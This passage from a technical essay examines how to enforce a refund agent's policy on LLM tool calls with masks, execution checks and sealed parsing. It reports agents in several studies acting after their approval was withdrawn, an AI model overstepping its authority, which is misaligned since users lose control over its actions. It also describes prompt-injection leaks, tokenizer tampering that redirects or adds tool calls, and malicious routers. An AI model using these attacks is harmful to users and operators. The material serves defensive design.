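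| No answer in time | 2,757 | 23% | 5 seconds (the limit) |

The first two columns of figures combine the three levels of randomness, and the last gives the range of the three medians. Most timeouts occurred in the middle of expressions. After `arr[i`, for example, the index might be `i`, `i + 1`, or an expression that starts with a longer name such as `ilist`, and the solver had to consider all the possibilities. The query became simple once the statement was complete. Maghera and colleagues concede that the delays make checking every token mostly infeasible, and suggest checking at the ends of statements instead.

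When the solver has no answer, AGDecode can either reject the token (conservative mode) or accept it (speculative mode). Conservative mode is sound but can block correct programs, and with these figures it would have meant rejecting tokens in nearly a quarter of queries. Speculative mode relies on a later query, which covers the whole program so far, to check the accepted token. The researchers used speculative mode, so the model's output was sometimes temporarily unverified.

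Speculative mode would be risky because an attacker could steer the model towards code that makes the solver time out. The system would have to refuse to run any program that had not passed a final query, and that query would again be a validator at the end.

The prototype also cannot backtrack. If a later query fails, the fault could lie in any token written since the last successful query. Sometimes the model was already stuck, because once it had written the asterisk that dereferences a pointer, it usually had no safe pointer to name. The system doesn't fully model memory, so it cannot guarantee memory safety in general. The paper gives examples of the mask working but no success rate, so it shows that such masks are possible but not how much they improve the finished programs.

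### Demands that something eventually happens

A shop's policy may also include duties, such as paying every refund it has approved. Some monitors watch a system's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Safety properties, such as the $500 limit, are rules that nothing bad ever happens. Every violation of one occurs at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

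A mask cannot enforce a rule that a shop must eventually pay a customer. However long the customer has waited, the shop could still pay tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block the seller's other actions until it provides the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

Within their limits, monitors don't have to look ahead as a mask does. Under a safety property, every prefix of an acceptable run is also acceptable. For example, if the shop may make ten refunds, it may also stop after three. So if a run has broken no rule so far, the system can complete it by stopping. A mask has to look ahead because stopping early can leave invalid output, such as half a JSON object. Monitors also combine easily, because stopping is always acceptable. Schneider notes that several monitors running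 together enforce all of their rules at once, without the dead end that the two lists of orders produced.

A deadline turns the duty to pay into a safety property, because a customer who is still unpaid after 14 days proves a violation. A monitor still cannot enforce it, since it cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. They compare two rules:

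- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this, because it can block logins while it waits.
- The system must deliver within three units of time after a request. A monitor cannot enforce this, because the violation happens when time passes.

Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, every violation must come from an action that the monitor can prevent. Second, a program must be able to decide which finite records are prefixes of acceptable runs. Third, the system must comply before it has done anything. The second condition is the mask's test of completability, applied to actions instead of text. An algorithm can determine whether a policy written as a finite automaton is enforceable, though this may take a lot of computation. No algorithm can do this for every policy that needs a stack.

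Schneider observes that a monitor can enforce a waiting limit measured in execution steps but not one measured in seconds, because it can halt the steps. Asadulaev's rule for token limits works for a similar reason. The decoder controls how many tokens the model writes, so it can ensure that a call finishes within its token budget. However, the decoder controls only the text, and a finished refund call is only a request for payment.

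A check before execution can do better here than a monitor because it can examine the whole program. For example, the restrictions on sLua guarantee in advance that a script will eventually halt. But no analysis of a script can guarantee that the bank's system will be working when a refund is due. Basin and colleagues also mention later models in which a monitor can insert actions. Such a monitor could make an overdue payment if the bank accepted it. Without such a monitor, the shop needs a scheduled job or an employee to pay approved refunds on time.

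### Information flow

The fifth rule in the shop's policy is that the note must not reveal another customer's data. A mask can forbid particular names and card numbers, but a note can leak information without containing any. Suppose the agent can read other customers' records, and an attacker sends it a message telling it to end the note with "Kind regards" if a certain neighbour has an open dispute, and with "Best wishes" otherwise. Both endings are harmless in themselves, so no inspection of a single note would find anything wrong. The note leaks the neighbour's data because its ending depends on the neighbour's record.

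Policies of this kind concern several possible runs at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs, whereas an ordinary property applies to each run separately. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. A rule can cover several tool calls without being a hyperproperty. The $500 daily limit, for example, covers several refunds, but one log of the day's payments is enough to detect a violation.

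A mask can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit adds no new outputs, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, suppose the agent chooses between its two endings at random. A mask built from private records might allow only "Kind regards" when the neighbour has a dispute. Although the mask would only remove an option, the ending would then carry information about whether there is a dispute.

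A mask could close the channel completely only by leaving the model no choice that the customer can observe. The `note` would have to be a fixed sentence, and something other than the model would have to set the amount and decide whether to refund, since the model could also send a signal through either one.

A check before execution can sometimes prove that an ordinary program doesn't leak. For some of these policies, two runs are enough to show a violation, and Clarkson and Schneider describe a technique for such cases called self-composition. The checker joins two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and tries to prove that their public outputs always match. This turns a question about two runs into a safety property of one larger program. Researchers developed the technique for programs with named variables. Such a proof is much harder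 for a language model, because its choice of ending depends on billions of numerical weights.

A monitor that sees only one run cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. Under the same rule, the shop's agent could not write notes after opening another customer's record. This would prevent the leak but also block many harmless notes. Tracking where each piece of data came from allows a more precise rule.

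Hamlen and colleagues show that rewriting a program can enforce a policy that a monitor cannot. In their example, administrators want to hide the existence of a secret file from untrusted programs. A monitor cannot enforce this because it would have to know how the program would have behaved without the file. The administrators can instead rewrite the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. They don't have to work out whether the program would have reacted to the file, because rewriting prevents any reaction and doesn't change the behavior of a program that would have ignored it.

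Hamlen and colleagues prove that rewriting cannot enforce some policies either. But the same idea is simple to apply to the refund agent. If the software that fetches records gives the model only those of the customer who is asking, the neighbour's dispute cannot influence the note.

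## Which rules depend on facts the mask cannot see?

A mask built from the tool's schema cannot enforce the second, third and fourth rules of the shop's policy, because they depend on facts that aren't in the text. These rules are easy to check with a database lookup or two each. Let $R(w, s)$ be a rule that depends on both the finished call $w$ and the state of the world $s$. If the same call is acceptable in one state and forbidden in another, a mask computed from $w$ alone must treat both cases alike, so it either allows the bad refund or blocks the good one. *Stateful CARS* (2026) draws the same contrast with fixed grammars, noting that for an agent that uses tools, the same continuation can be legal or illegal depending on what the tools returned.

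### Four kinds of missing fact

The second rule requires the order to belong to the customer who is asking. Two facts decide this: the customer's identity, which the login system holds, and the order's owner, which is in the order database. Suppose the customer with orders A-1042 and B-2077 gets the agent to write this:

`{"order_id": "A-1077", "amount": 120, "note": "Arrived broken"}`

The call fits the schema and would be fine if the owner of A-1077 had asked for it. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that query company databases, where a wrong identifier can produce a valid query with a wrong answer. Ahmed wants software outside the model to determine who is asking and which record they mean. In a synthetic test with 21 questions, an agent that turned questions straight into queries violated policy seven times, while an agent with separate checks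 never did. Both started from the same interpretation of each question. Ahmed designed the test around those checks, so it shows what they do but not how often real agents need them.

The third rule forbids a second refund for the same order. Whether the order has already been refunded is recorded in the payment ledger. The first refund call for A-1042 is allowed, but an identical second call is forbidden. A duplicate refund can happen without an attacker. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, note that a response can time out after the system has already made the change. If the agent takes the missing reply for a failure and tries again, the shop refunds the order twice.

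The fourth rule limits a customer to $500 in refunds per day. Whether a refund is allowed depends on the day's total in the ledger, which other agents' calls also change. Suppose the customer has already received $300 today and writes to the shop by both chat and email, and a separate copy of the agent answers each. The chat agent proposes $120 for A-1042, and the email agent proposes $150 for B-2077. Each finds a total of $300 in the ledger and correctly calculates that its own refund would bring it to $420 or $450. Both refunds go through, and the customer has received $570.

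Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, uses the term stale authorization for acting on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each transfer one credit from different accounts. Together the transfers bring the team's total to 11, but a check for conflicting changes to the same account would miss the problem. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, makes the more general point that agents can cause harm through a series of individually valid requests, which checking each request separately cannot catch.

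The last kind of missing fact is whether a well-formed value is true, or is what the user meant. "Arrived broken" may be a lie, and the shop's databases don't record what was in the parcel. A customer who bought two lamps may ask to return "the lamp", and the agent may pick the wrong one. Both orders belong to the customer, so looking up the owner won't expose the mistake. The shop can look up the other three kinds of fact, but for this one somebody has to ask the customer, request a photo or use their judgement, so an execution check can't do much better than a mask.

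### Rebuilding the mask for each call

But a mask can be built from live data for each request, as Louf proposes. When a customer writes to the shop, the server would read their identity from the login session, fetch their unrefunded orders, add up today's refunds and compile a schema for that one call. With two eligible orders and $300 already refunded, the model could write only A-1042 or B-2077, and no amount above $200. Because the order number comes first, the mask could also limit the amount to what that order cost.

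This stops a prompt injection from making the model write a stranger's order number. Ownership rarely changes during a conversation, so for the second rule the mask is nearly as good as a lookup at the moment of payment, provided that its list is correct and the executor runs the call the mask allowed.

Speed is not a problem for one customer's orders, because Xu and Bouyarmane's method compiles much longer lists quickly. It could be a problem for an agent that helps the shop's staff with any of several million orders, or for one whose permitted values change whenever a tool returns something new. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), existing engines have greatly reduced the computation needed for masking when the grammar is fixed or already available. A grammar that changes during the run needs further techniques.

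A list of permitted values can also cause a new kind of error. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that when a model has to pick from a list of tool names, the option most easily lost is to call no tool. The same can happen with order numbers. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on a friend's order, A-1077. Without the list, the agent might write A-1077, and a later check could reject it. With the list, once the agent has started a refund call, it has to name A-1042 or B-2077, so the shop may refund an order that nobody complained about, and software can't detect that mistake. To avoid this, the schema needs a value for "none of these", and the executor has to treat it as no refund.

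### The time-of-check gap

Even a perfect list describes the past. If the server reads the state $s_0$ to build the mask, and the refund takes effect in a later state $s_1$, then the mask guarantees $R(w, s_0)$ but the shop needs $R(w, s_1)$. The time-of-check gap is the interval between checking a condition and acting on it, in which the condition can change. Here is how it could produce a double refund, with invented times:

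| Seconds | Refund agent | Elsewhere in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The server finds that A-1042 is unrefunded and builds the mask | |
| 1.1 | The model has written the order number A-1042 | |
| 1.5 | | An employee refunds A-1042 by phone |
| 2.8 | The model finishes the note and closes the call | |
| 3.0 | The executor pays $120 for A-1042 again | |

Rebuilding the mask at every token would only partly solve the problem. By the time the employee issues the refund, the order number is already in the text, and a mask can't remove it. The mask could still stop the model from closing the call, which would prevent this particular double refund. But it would miss any change in the last 0.2 seconds before the call executes, and that gap grows if the executor queues calls. If a manager has to approve the refund, the gap may last hours, and the approval itself can be out of date by the time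 the call executes.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this gap in language-model agents. It used 66 tasks in banking, travel and office work that required at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of these as having an early call that read something and a later call that assumed it hadn't changed. These 56 tasks are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. In one environment, an agent running on GPT-4o took an average of 1.7 seconds between two such calls. Combining the calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. Together with a monitor for risky pairs of calls, these two defences reduced the share of runs that contained the weakness from 12% to 8%.

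Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested 10 open-source agents that operate a web browser, and all of them failed on at least one kind of page change. In one test, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. Agents that click on screen coordinates also clicked pop-ups that had appeared over the intended button. Agents that name the target page element often avoided the pop-ups, but they still failed when a price changed or a one-time code expired. A stateful mask has the same limitation, since it makes the agent name a real order but can't stop the facts about that order from changing. The researchers' defence cancels an action if the page has changed since the agent looked. This reduces the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second,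 but they concede that browser-side software cannot eliminate it completely.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is the closest to masking, because their models wrote every proposal as constrained JSON. The models proposed changes to computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. In many cases, the facts had changed since the model read them. For models that never declined to act, running the proposals directly was unsafe 41.7% of the time. The researchers chose how many cases would contain a harmful change, so the rate doesn't estimate how often unsafe actions happen in practice. It was identical for models with 4 billion and 31 billion parameters, which makes sense, since neither could know about the change.

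They also tested a separate check just before the write. When they forced the change into the interval between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without the check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the check were unsafe, while without it the unsafe share of writes reached 66% in one setting. A late check therefore works well against accidents but poorly against someone who can choose the timing. A customer who keeps sending the same request through two channels at once has some control over the timing. Closing the gap requires the check and the payment to happen as a single step.

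### Several agents, one limit

Limits on totals are the hardest rules for a stateful mask to enforce, because agents can exceed a limit together even when each agent's mask is accurate. In the example above, both agents would get a mask that allows up to $200, and both could use the full amount.

Peng measured this with 256 transfers competing for a budget with room for 50. The policy engine Cedar received the current total with each request, much as a mask builder would, but about 81 went through. Every method that protected the total between the check and the payment let through exactly 50. Watching the record that is about to change doesn't solve the problem either. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, another process used up a shared quota after the agent had read it. The record the agent was going to change stayed the same, so all three of their guards let the action through.

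A mask builder could instead reserve the money. It would set aside $200 in the ledger when it builds a mask that allows $200, and the next agent's mask would allow nothing until the first agent had finished. Peng tested reservations for requests that were waiting for human approval. No approval went stale, and the system could refuse competing requests immediately. For the shop, this works only if every refund is checked against the reservation, including those issued by the employee on the phone. The shop also has to release the money when a conversation ends without a refund. With reservations, the ledger enforces the limit, and the mask keeps the model from proposing refunds that the ledger would reject.

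### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Permissions can also outlast their purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies coding agents that receive access to a file for one subtask and keep it for the rest of the job. The proposed system, PORTICO, gives the agent a temporary handle, a reference to one file and one kind of access. When a trusted event, such as a passing test, ends the subtask, PORTICO withdraws the handle. The read and write tools accept only handles from a list that changes as permissions open and close, so a stateful mask could enforce the list.

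Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. After the subtask had ended, that system let the agent read the file again in 10 out of 10 runs, and PORTICO in none. In a scripted test with writes, the figures were 6 out of 6 and none. These results follow almost directly from the design, since a permission that nobody withdraws continues to work, and they don't show how often agents misuse old permissions. But in a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs and the other system completed all 42, partly because PORTICO withdrew some permissions before the agent had finished with them.

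PORTICO also checks each handle again when the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro says that in systems where calls overlap, this check has to happen immediately before the action, because a permission can end while a call is on its way. When the model could propose actions from a much broader menu but faced the same check, it still carried out no forbidden actions in 20 runs. The check blocked 84 proposals with the broad menu and 67 with the narrow one, but in another small test the difference went the other way. So the check was enough to prevent the forbidden actions, and narrowing the menu had no consistent effect on how many the model proposed.

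*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looks at approvals that someone withdraws while the agent is working. Three of its tasks are close to the refund agent's job: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. In each, the approval was withdrawn just before the agent's first change to the database. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 made the change anyway in all three tasks. The benchmark still gave them a full score, because it compares only the contents of the database.

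Telling the model about the change helps a lot. In a larger set of tasks with 36 such changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 tasks without authority when it received no signal and one when it received a notice. Sonnet 5.5 went from 30 to none. A tool for looking up the current status helped less consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 cases and completed two tasks without authority, but Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 cases and completed 22 without authority.

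Stale approvals also occur in products. The same paper lists 17 security flaws that the makers of three AI agents have fixed. In five of them, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. In one case, the agent ran a script that had changed since the user approved running it.

### Where the mask's data comes from

A stateful mask is only as trustworthy as the data it uses. If the server takes the customer's identity from the login session, an attacker would have to break into the account to reach its orders. If the server instead uses a customer number that the model extracted from an email, an attacker can use prompt injection to choose whose orders the mask allows.

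Zheng and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem, with no attacker. One of their guards allows a change only if the record still has the version number the agent read. When the surrounding software stored that number, no unsafe writes got through. When the guard relied on the number the model wrote, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes happened to match the record's new version. One small model, Phi-4-mini, miswrote the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and its rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%.

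Louf's rule that a tool accepts only references returned by an earlier tool is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose the refund agent may use any order number that a search of the customer's messages returns. An attacker can then add A-1077 to the allowed order numbers by writing it in a message. The rule checks where a value came from, but not whether the customer has a right to use it.

A mask builder can also use only current facts and still infer a permission that nobody gave. In a case adapted from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a manager approves a refund for A-1042 because the parcel is missing. The customer then changes the claim to damage, and the manager approves the new claim but later withdraws that approval. A mask builder might check separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval matches the current claim. Both checks pass, but the first finds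 the approval for the missing parcel and the second finds the withdrawn approval for damage. The builder has to look for a single approval that passes both checks, and in this case there is none.

Someone also has to write the queries and rules that the builder uses. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. If the shop's query for a customer's orders also returns orders from everyone else at the same address, even a flawless mask will let the agent refund a flatmate's order.

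## Is the call that runs the call the mask approved?

A mask approves a sequence of token numbers, but the shop's executor acts on an order number and an amount. Several programs convert the tokens into those values after the mask has finished. Even a perfect mask built from current data protects the shop only if those programs don't change the call.

### The path of a call

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the first steps in vLLM, a widely used inference server (the software that runs a model and answers requests). The server applies the mask, samples a token number, and then detokenises it, which means looking up the text for that number. It also searches the text for stop strings, which developers choose to signal the end of the output. If it finds one, it cuts the text there and ends the request. A stop string that happened to occur in a refund's `note` would therefore leave an incomplete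 JSON object, even though the mask had allowed every token.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace the rest of the path. It includes the execution check, a test outside the model and its decoder that decides whether a call may take effect. A refund call might go through these stages:

| Stage | What it does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Applies the mask and picks token numbers | |
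| Detokeniser | Turns the numbers into text and cuts it at stop strings | The text for a number, and where the text ends |
| Inference server | Finds the tool call in the text and turns it into an object | Where the call starts and ends |
| Gateway | Passes the call on, often in another provider's format | Anything |
| Client library and agent framework | Parse the arguments and look up the tool | Repeated, missing or extra fields |
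| Execution check | Parses the arguments, decides and logs the decision | Which values the decision covers |
| Executor | Parses the arguments again and acts on them | Which values take effect |

The mask covers only the first row. Even without an attacker, later stages can handle a truncated call differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a call off in the middle of the number 12. Strict parsers rejected it, but a parser from the agent framework LangChain completed the object and returned 1. The same kind of truncation could turn a $120 refund into a valid $12 refund.

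### Altered tokenizers

The table that turns token numbers into text usually comes with the model, in a text file called `tokenizer.json`. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, showed that editing one string in this file can change a model's tool calls. The edit doesn't change the weights or the token numbers the model picks, but one of those numbers now stands for different text. In three demonstrations, such an edit redirected web addresses through an attacker's server, replaced a harmless command with one that deletes a file, and added to every legitimate tool call a second one that could send passwords and keys to the attacker. The attack works in three model file formats and survives fine-tuning, which doesn't regenerate the table.

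NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a similar attack on an access decision, in which the model correctly outputs the token for "deny" but the tokenizer decodes it as "allow". An altered table can also corrupt the input, so that the model receives "allow" when the user wrote "deny".

Divyanshu didn't test a masked model, but an altered tokenizer file would normally affect the mask too. XGrammar, an engine that computes masks, compiles each grammar against the tokenizer's vocabulary, and vLLM loads the tokenizer for its masks from the model's own configuration.

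Suppose the model writes 120 as the tokens "12" and "0", and an attacker changes the text of the first token to "50". If the mask and the detokeniser both use the altered table, the mask allows both tokens because 500 is within the limit, and the customer receives $500 instead of $120. If the attacker had chosen "90", the mask would have blocked the zero because 900 is over the limit, and the refund would have been $90. In both cases the refund stays within the limit, but the model no longer controls the amount.

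The result is worse if only the detokeniser uses the altered table. The mask approves what it treats as 120, but the detokeniser outputs 900, which exceeds the limit. The same mismatch turned $500 into $5,000 in the earlier example. It could happen if an attacker replaced the file after the mask engine loaded it but before the detokeniser did. vLLM runs detokenisation outside the loop that runs the model, so a developer shouldn't assume that the mask engine and detokeniser use the same copy.

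Sharing a table also does little to protect fields with loose rules. The mask allows almost any text in the `note` field, and it allows a valid extra tool call if the grammar permits several calls. Holmes (2026) notes in *Tampered Tokenizers* that the output in HiddenLayer's demonstrations remains syntactically valid, so a syntax check alone would not expose it.

The recommended defences treat the tokenizer as part of the software that needs protecting:

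- Keep versions of the tokenizer and audit changes to it.
- Verify the file at runtime. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could point the program to a different cache directory, which a check of the stored file would miss.
- Log token numbers as well as text. Otherwise investigators may be unable to tell whether the model or the tokenizer produced a strange call.
- Sign the whole model package and refuse to load it if verification fails. Holmes recommends the open-source project model-transparency for signing, and a tool that blocks unverified models on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines.

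A signature shows that nobody has changed the package since someone signed it. It doesn't help if the signer had already altered the tokenizer, so the shop also has to decide whose signatures to trust.

### Servers and gateways outside the shop's control

If the shop rents its model, it can't inspect the tokenizer or the mask. It can ask for constrained decoding, but it has no direct way to confirm that the server applied it. This falls short of Anderson's second requirement, that the system must always invoke the check. The fake server in ctrlaidel's demonstration was an extreme case, because it had no model or mask.

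Many agents also reach their models through a router, a service that offers several providers' models through one account. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary encryption doesn't prevent tampering, because the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange. It can replace a tool call with another that fits the schema, and the client never sees the original.

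In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones, and found that one paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, which suggests that a short test could miss others. According to Liu and colleagues, no provider uses cryptography to guarantee that a response reaches the client unchanged.

A server can also ignore a restriction without any clear sign of an attack. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent requests to 20 relays, another name for such routers, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay, even though the requests had explicitly disabled tool calls. The official services returned none, and neither did the relays when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The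 researchers couldn't tell whether the relays had altered the responses, translated them badly or received them from a model that ignored the setting. They found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 responses to harmless coding requests. The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. But "call no tools" is about the simplest restriction a client can request, and a client that relied on the server to enforce it would sometimes have received tool calls anyway. Wu and colleagues recommend enforcing tool permissions in the client.

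*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) argues that allow-lists and reviews of responses assume the provider produced the response. Some rules don't depend on that assumption. An execution check that rejects refunds over $500 works whether the model or a router wrote the amount. But it can't detect a router that replaces order A-1042 with B-2077 when both orders belong to the customer and qualify for a refund.

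Detecting that kind of change requires a protected path from the provider. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS, whose message-handling code runs in a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or modify. The client verifies which code is running there before it sends the request. The trusted code is only 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds per request. In their tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack that Liu and colleagues defined. Its protection depends on an honest provider and sound hardware. AEGIS only carries messages unchanged, so it can't show that the provider applied a mask.

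### Two readings of the same JSON

Parser disagreement means that two programs read the same bytes as different calls. The JSON standard recommends that field names in an object be unique, but it doesn't define how parsers should handle duplicates. JavaScript keeps the last copy of a repeated field, some parsers keep the first, and others reject the text. Go's standard parser also ignores case in field names.

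Suppose a refund call contains `order_id` twice, first with the customer's own A-1042 and then with a stranger's A-1077. An execution check that keeps the first copy approves a refund for A-1042 and logs it. An executor that keeps the last copy refunds A-1077. Both programs work as documented, and the mismatch doesn't appear in the log. A mask can prevent the model from writing such a call, because a grammar can list each field exactly once, but it can't stop a gateway from adding the second copy later.

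Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical inputs to twelve parser configurations, eleven of them deployed software. In 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, the two parsers read different values for at least one key that was repeated or disguised, meaning that it differed from the real name only in letter case or in an invisible character at the end. No pair disagreed on ordinary inputs, so 43 is the number of combinations an attacker might exploit and doesn't measure how often normal calls go wrong.

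Numbers can also cause mismatches. Two official software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, handled every repeated or disguised key the same way. But on 21 of 22 inputs with unusual numbers, one kit accepted the call and the other rejected it. For example, one converts the text "12" into a number and the other doesn't.

The researchers also collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from 106 public servers. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) gave different arguments or verdicts depending on which software processed them. For 17 of these, some validators accepted the schema itself as valid and others rejected it. The rest gave different results because some programs fill in default values and others don't. If the refund tool had an optional `method` field that defaulted to the original card, the check might run on a call with no method while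 the executor received one. This would matter only if the shop's policy depended on the method, so most of the 558 schemas may be harmless in practice.

Some disagreements have serious consequences. In a test with an airline booking tool, the researchers got an executor to cancel another customer's reservation and refund $1,203, while the log named the user's own reservation. To do this, an attacker would need to control a program on the call's path and alter the call after the last step that would have cleaned up the JSON.

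Prompt injection alone is less effective. The researchers asked ten models to copy text containing repeated and disguised keys, and saw none of them write such a key into the call itself. They could check for repeated keys in only 195 trials, where the service returned the model's raw text. The other services returned parsed objects, which don't show whether a key was repeated.

The results were different for JSON inside a string, such as a settings file that a tool takes as one long text argument and parses itself. When asked to copy such text exactly, the models kept a repeated key in 81 of 86 calls and a key with changed letter case in 82 of 84. When the researchers replayed those 82 calls, a check written in Python and an executor written in Go parsed each one differently. An ordinary mask wouldn't prevent this, because it treats the inner JSON as characters in a string.

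OpenAI's strict mode fixed a milder problem. Without it, five of the six commercial models left out an optional field in all 40 of their calls, so programs that fill in defaults ended up with different arguments than programs that don't. In strict mode, every call was complete. However, strict mode rejected one kind of schema, and it can't control what a gateway writes later or what a malicious tool server puts in its schema.

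### Parsing once

Strict validation hardly helped. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz created 7,412 inputs with altered keys, values and numbers. When the check kept the first copy of a repeated key and the executor kept the last, 361 of these inputs caused the executor to run the attacker's action. When the check also validated each call against the schema, 352 still did. The calls were valid as the validator parsed them, but the executor parsed the original bytes again and got a different result.

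Two other defences had similar weaknesses. Having the check parse the call once and forward the original bytes left the number at 361. Comparing two parsers' results caught only the differences between those two, so it failed when both misread a call the same way or when the executor used a third parser.

The successful defence removes the second reading:

1. One parser reads the original call, including any string that the operator has marked as JSON.
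2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in their defaults.
3. The check examines the resulting object, and the executor runs that same object.
4. If the check and the executor are separate programs, the check writes the object in a standard form and seals it with a key they share. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything.

None of the 7,412 inputs got through this defence with any of the six tested combinations of check and executor, and the defence blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. Each part was necessary. Without the step that drops unapproved fields, 48 inputs got through with one parser, and without the step that parses JSON inside strings, up to 148 did. Without the seal, an attacker between the check and the executor could add a repeated key, which took effect on five of six executors.

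The seal also covers the call's ID, which matters when a model makes several calls at once. In one test, the check matched its decisions to calls by their order, while the executor looked them up by ID. A deletion that the check had refused ran in 10 of 18 trials without the seal and in none with it.

Dropping unapproved fields also protects against a dishonest tool server. In another test, a server copied a legitimate file-reading tool and added one required field. The agent read a note with instructions for filling in the field, and in 29 of 30 trials the models entered the name of the user's computer. The check used the original tool's schema, which allowed extra fields, so it approved the calls and didn't log the added field. A mask built from the dishonest server's schema would have made this worse by forcing the model to write the field. The shared parse removed the field before the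 call reached the server.

This defence ensures that the call that is checked is the call that runs, but it doesn't show who wrote that call. If a router changes the order number before the first parse, the check applies only to the changed number. Someone also has to mark which strings contain JSON, and none of the schemas in the survey had such marks.

### Text that a second interpreter reads

Some tool-call arguments contain code in another language, such as an SQL query or a shell command. The mask usually requires only that such an argument be a valid JSON string, so it allows both a query that reads one order and a query that deletes every order.

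The refund agent could have this problem even though it never writes SQL on purpose. Suppose its executor inserts the `note` into a database command, and the model writes "The lamp's shade arrived broken". The apostrophe is an ordinary character in JSON, but in SQL it can mark the end of a piece of text, so the database may read the rest of the note as part of the command. This command would probably just fail, but an attacker who could influence the note could choose text that the database would execute.

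A mask can also constrain the inner text. Red Hat (2025) notes that developers can write grammars for SQL queries or particular command patterns, and Louf's restricted sales queries would need such a grammar. The grammar has to describe the text as the second interpreter will read it, after the JSON parser has removed JSON's escape characters. If a shell command starts a Python program that sends an SQL query, each language needs its own rules.

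The text may also change before the interpreter receives it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from six developers' coding sessions on Windows. The researchers replayed the calls without executing them, to see what each program on the path received. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. It merged pairs of backslashes and cut off long commands. Of the calls with merged backslashes that had originally run, 80.7% did the wrong thing without reporting an error. Of all the shell calls in the sessions, including those that went through another shell, about 2.5% changed.

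These sessions had no attacker, and the model had written the commands correctly. A mask could therefore have approved a safe command while the shell ran a different one. The problem depends heavily on the setup. On Linux, commands that the software passed directly to the shell as an argument arrived unchanged in every recorded call, including more than 161,000 from one outside source.

Adding more quotation marks or escape characters often moves the problem to the next parser. Yang and colleagues instead deliver the command through a channel that the intermediate program doesn't parse, such as a file, and refuse the call if no such channel exists. In their benchmark, this recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a call had changed.

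For the refund agent, the equivalent is to send the database a fixed command and supply the order number, amount and note separately as values. The database then never parses the note as SQL, so it treats the apostrophe in "lamp's" as ordinary text.

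## How can the mask itself be incomplete or wrong?

The proof that a mask works assumes that the engine enforces the whole rule, the server applies the mask to every tool call, and the rule matches what the shop wants. Each assumption can fail on its own. An engine may ignore part of a schema, a server's settings may leave tool calls unmasked, and even an engine that works perfectly will enforce a mistaken rule.

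### What the engines enforce

JSON Schema has many keywords, and the large providers enforce only some of them. The obvious way to write the $500 limit is `maximum: 500`. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists `maximum` as supported, while Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists it as unsupported. The two companies differ on other keywords too:

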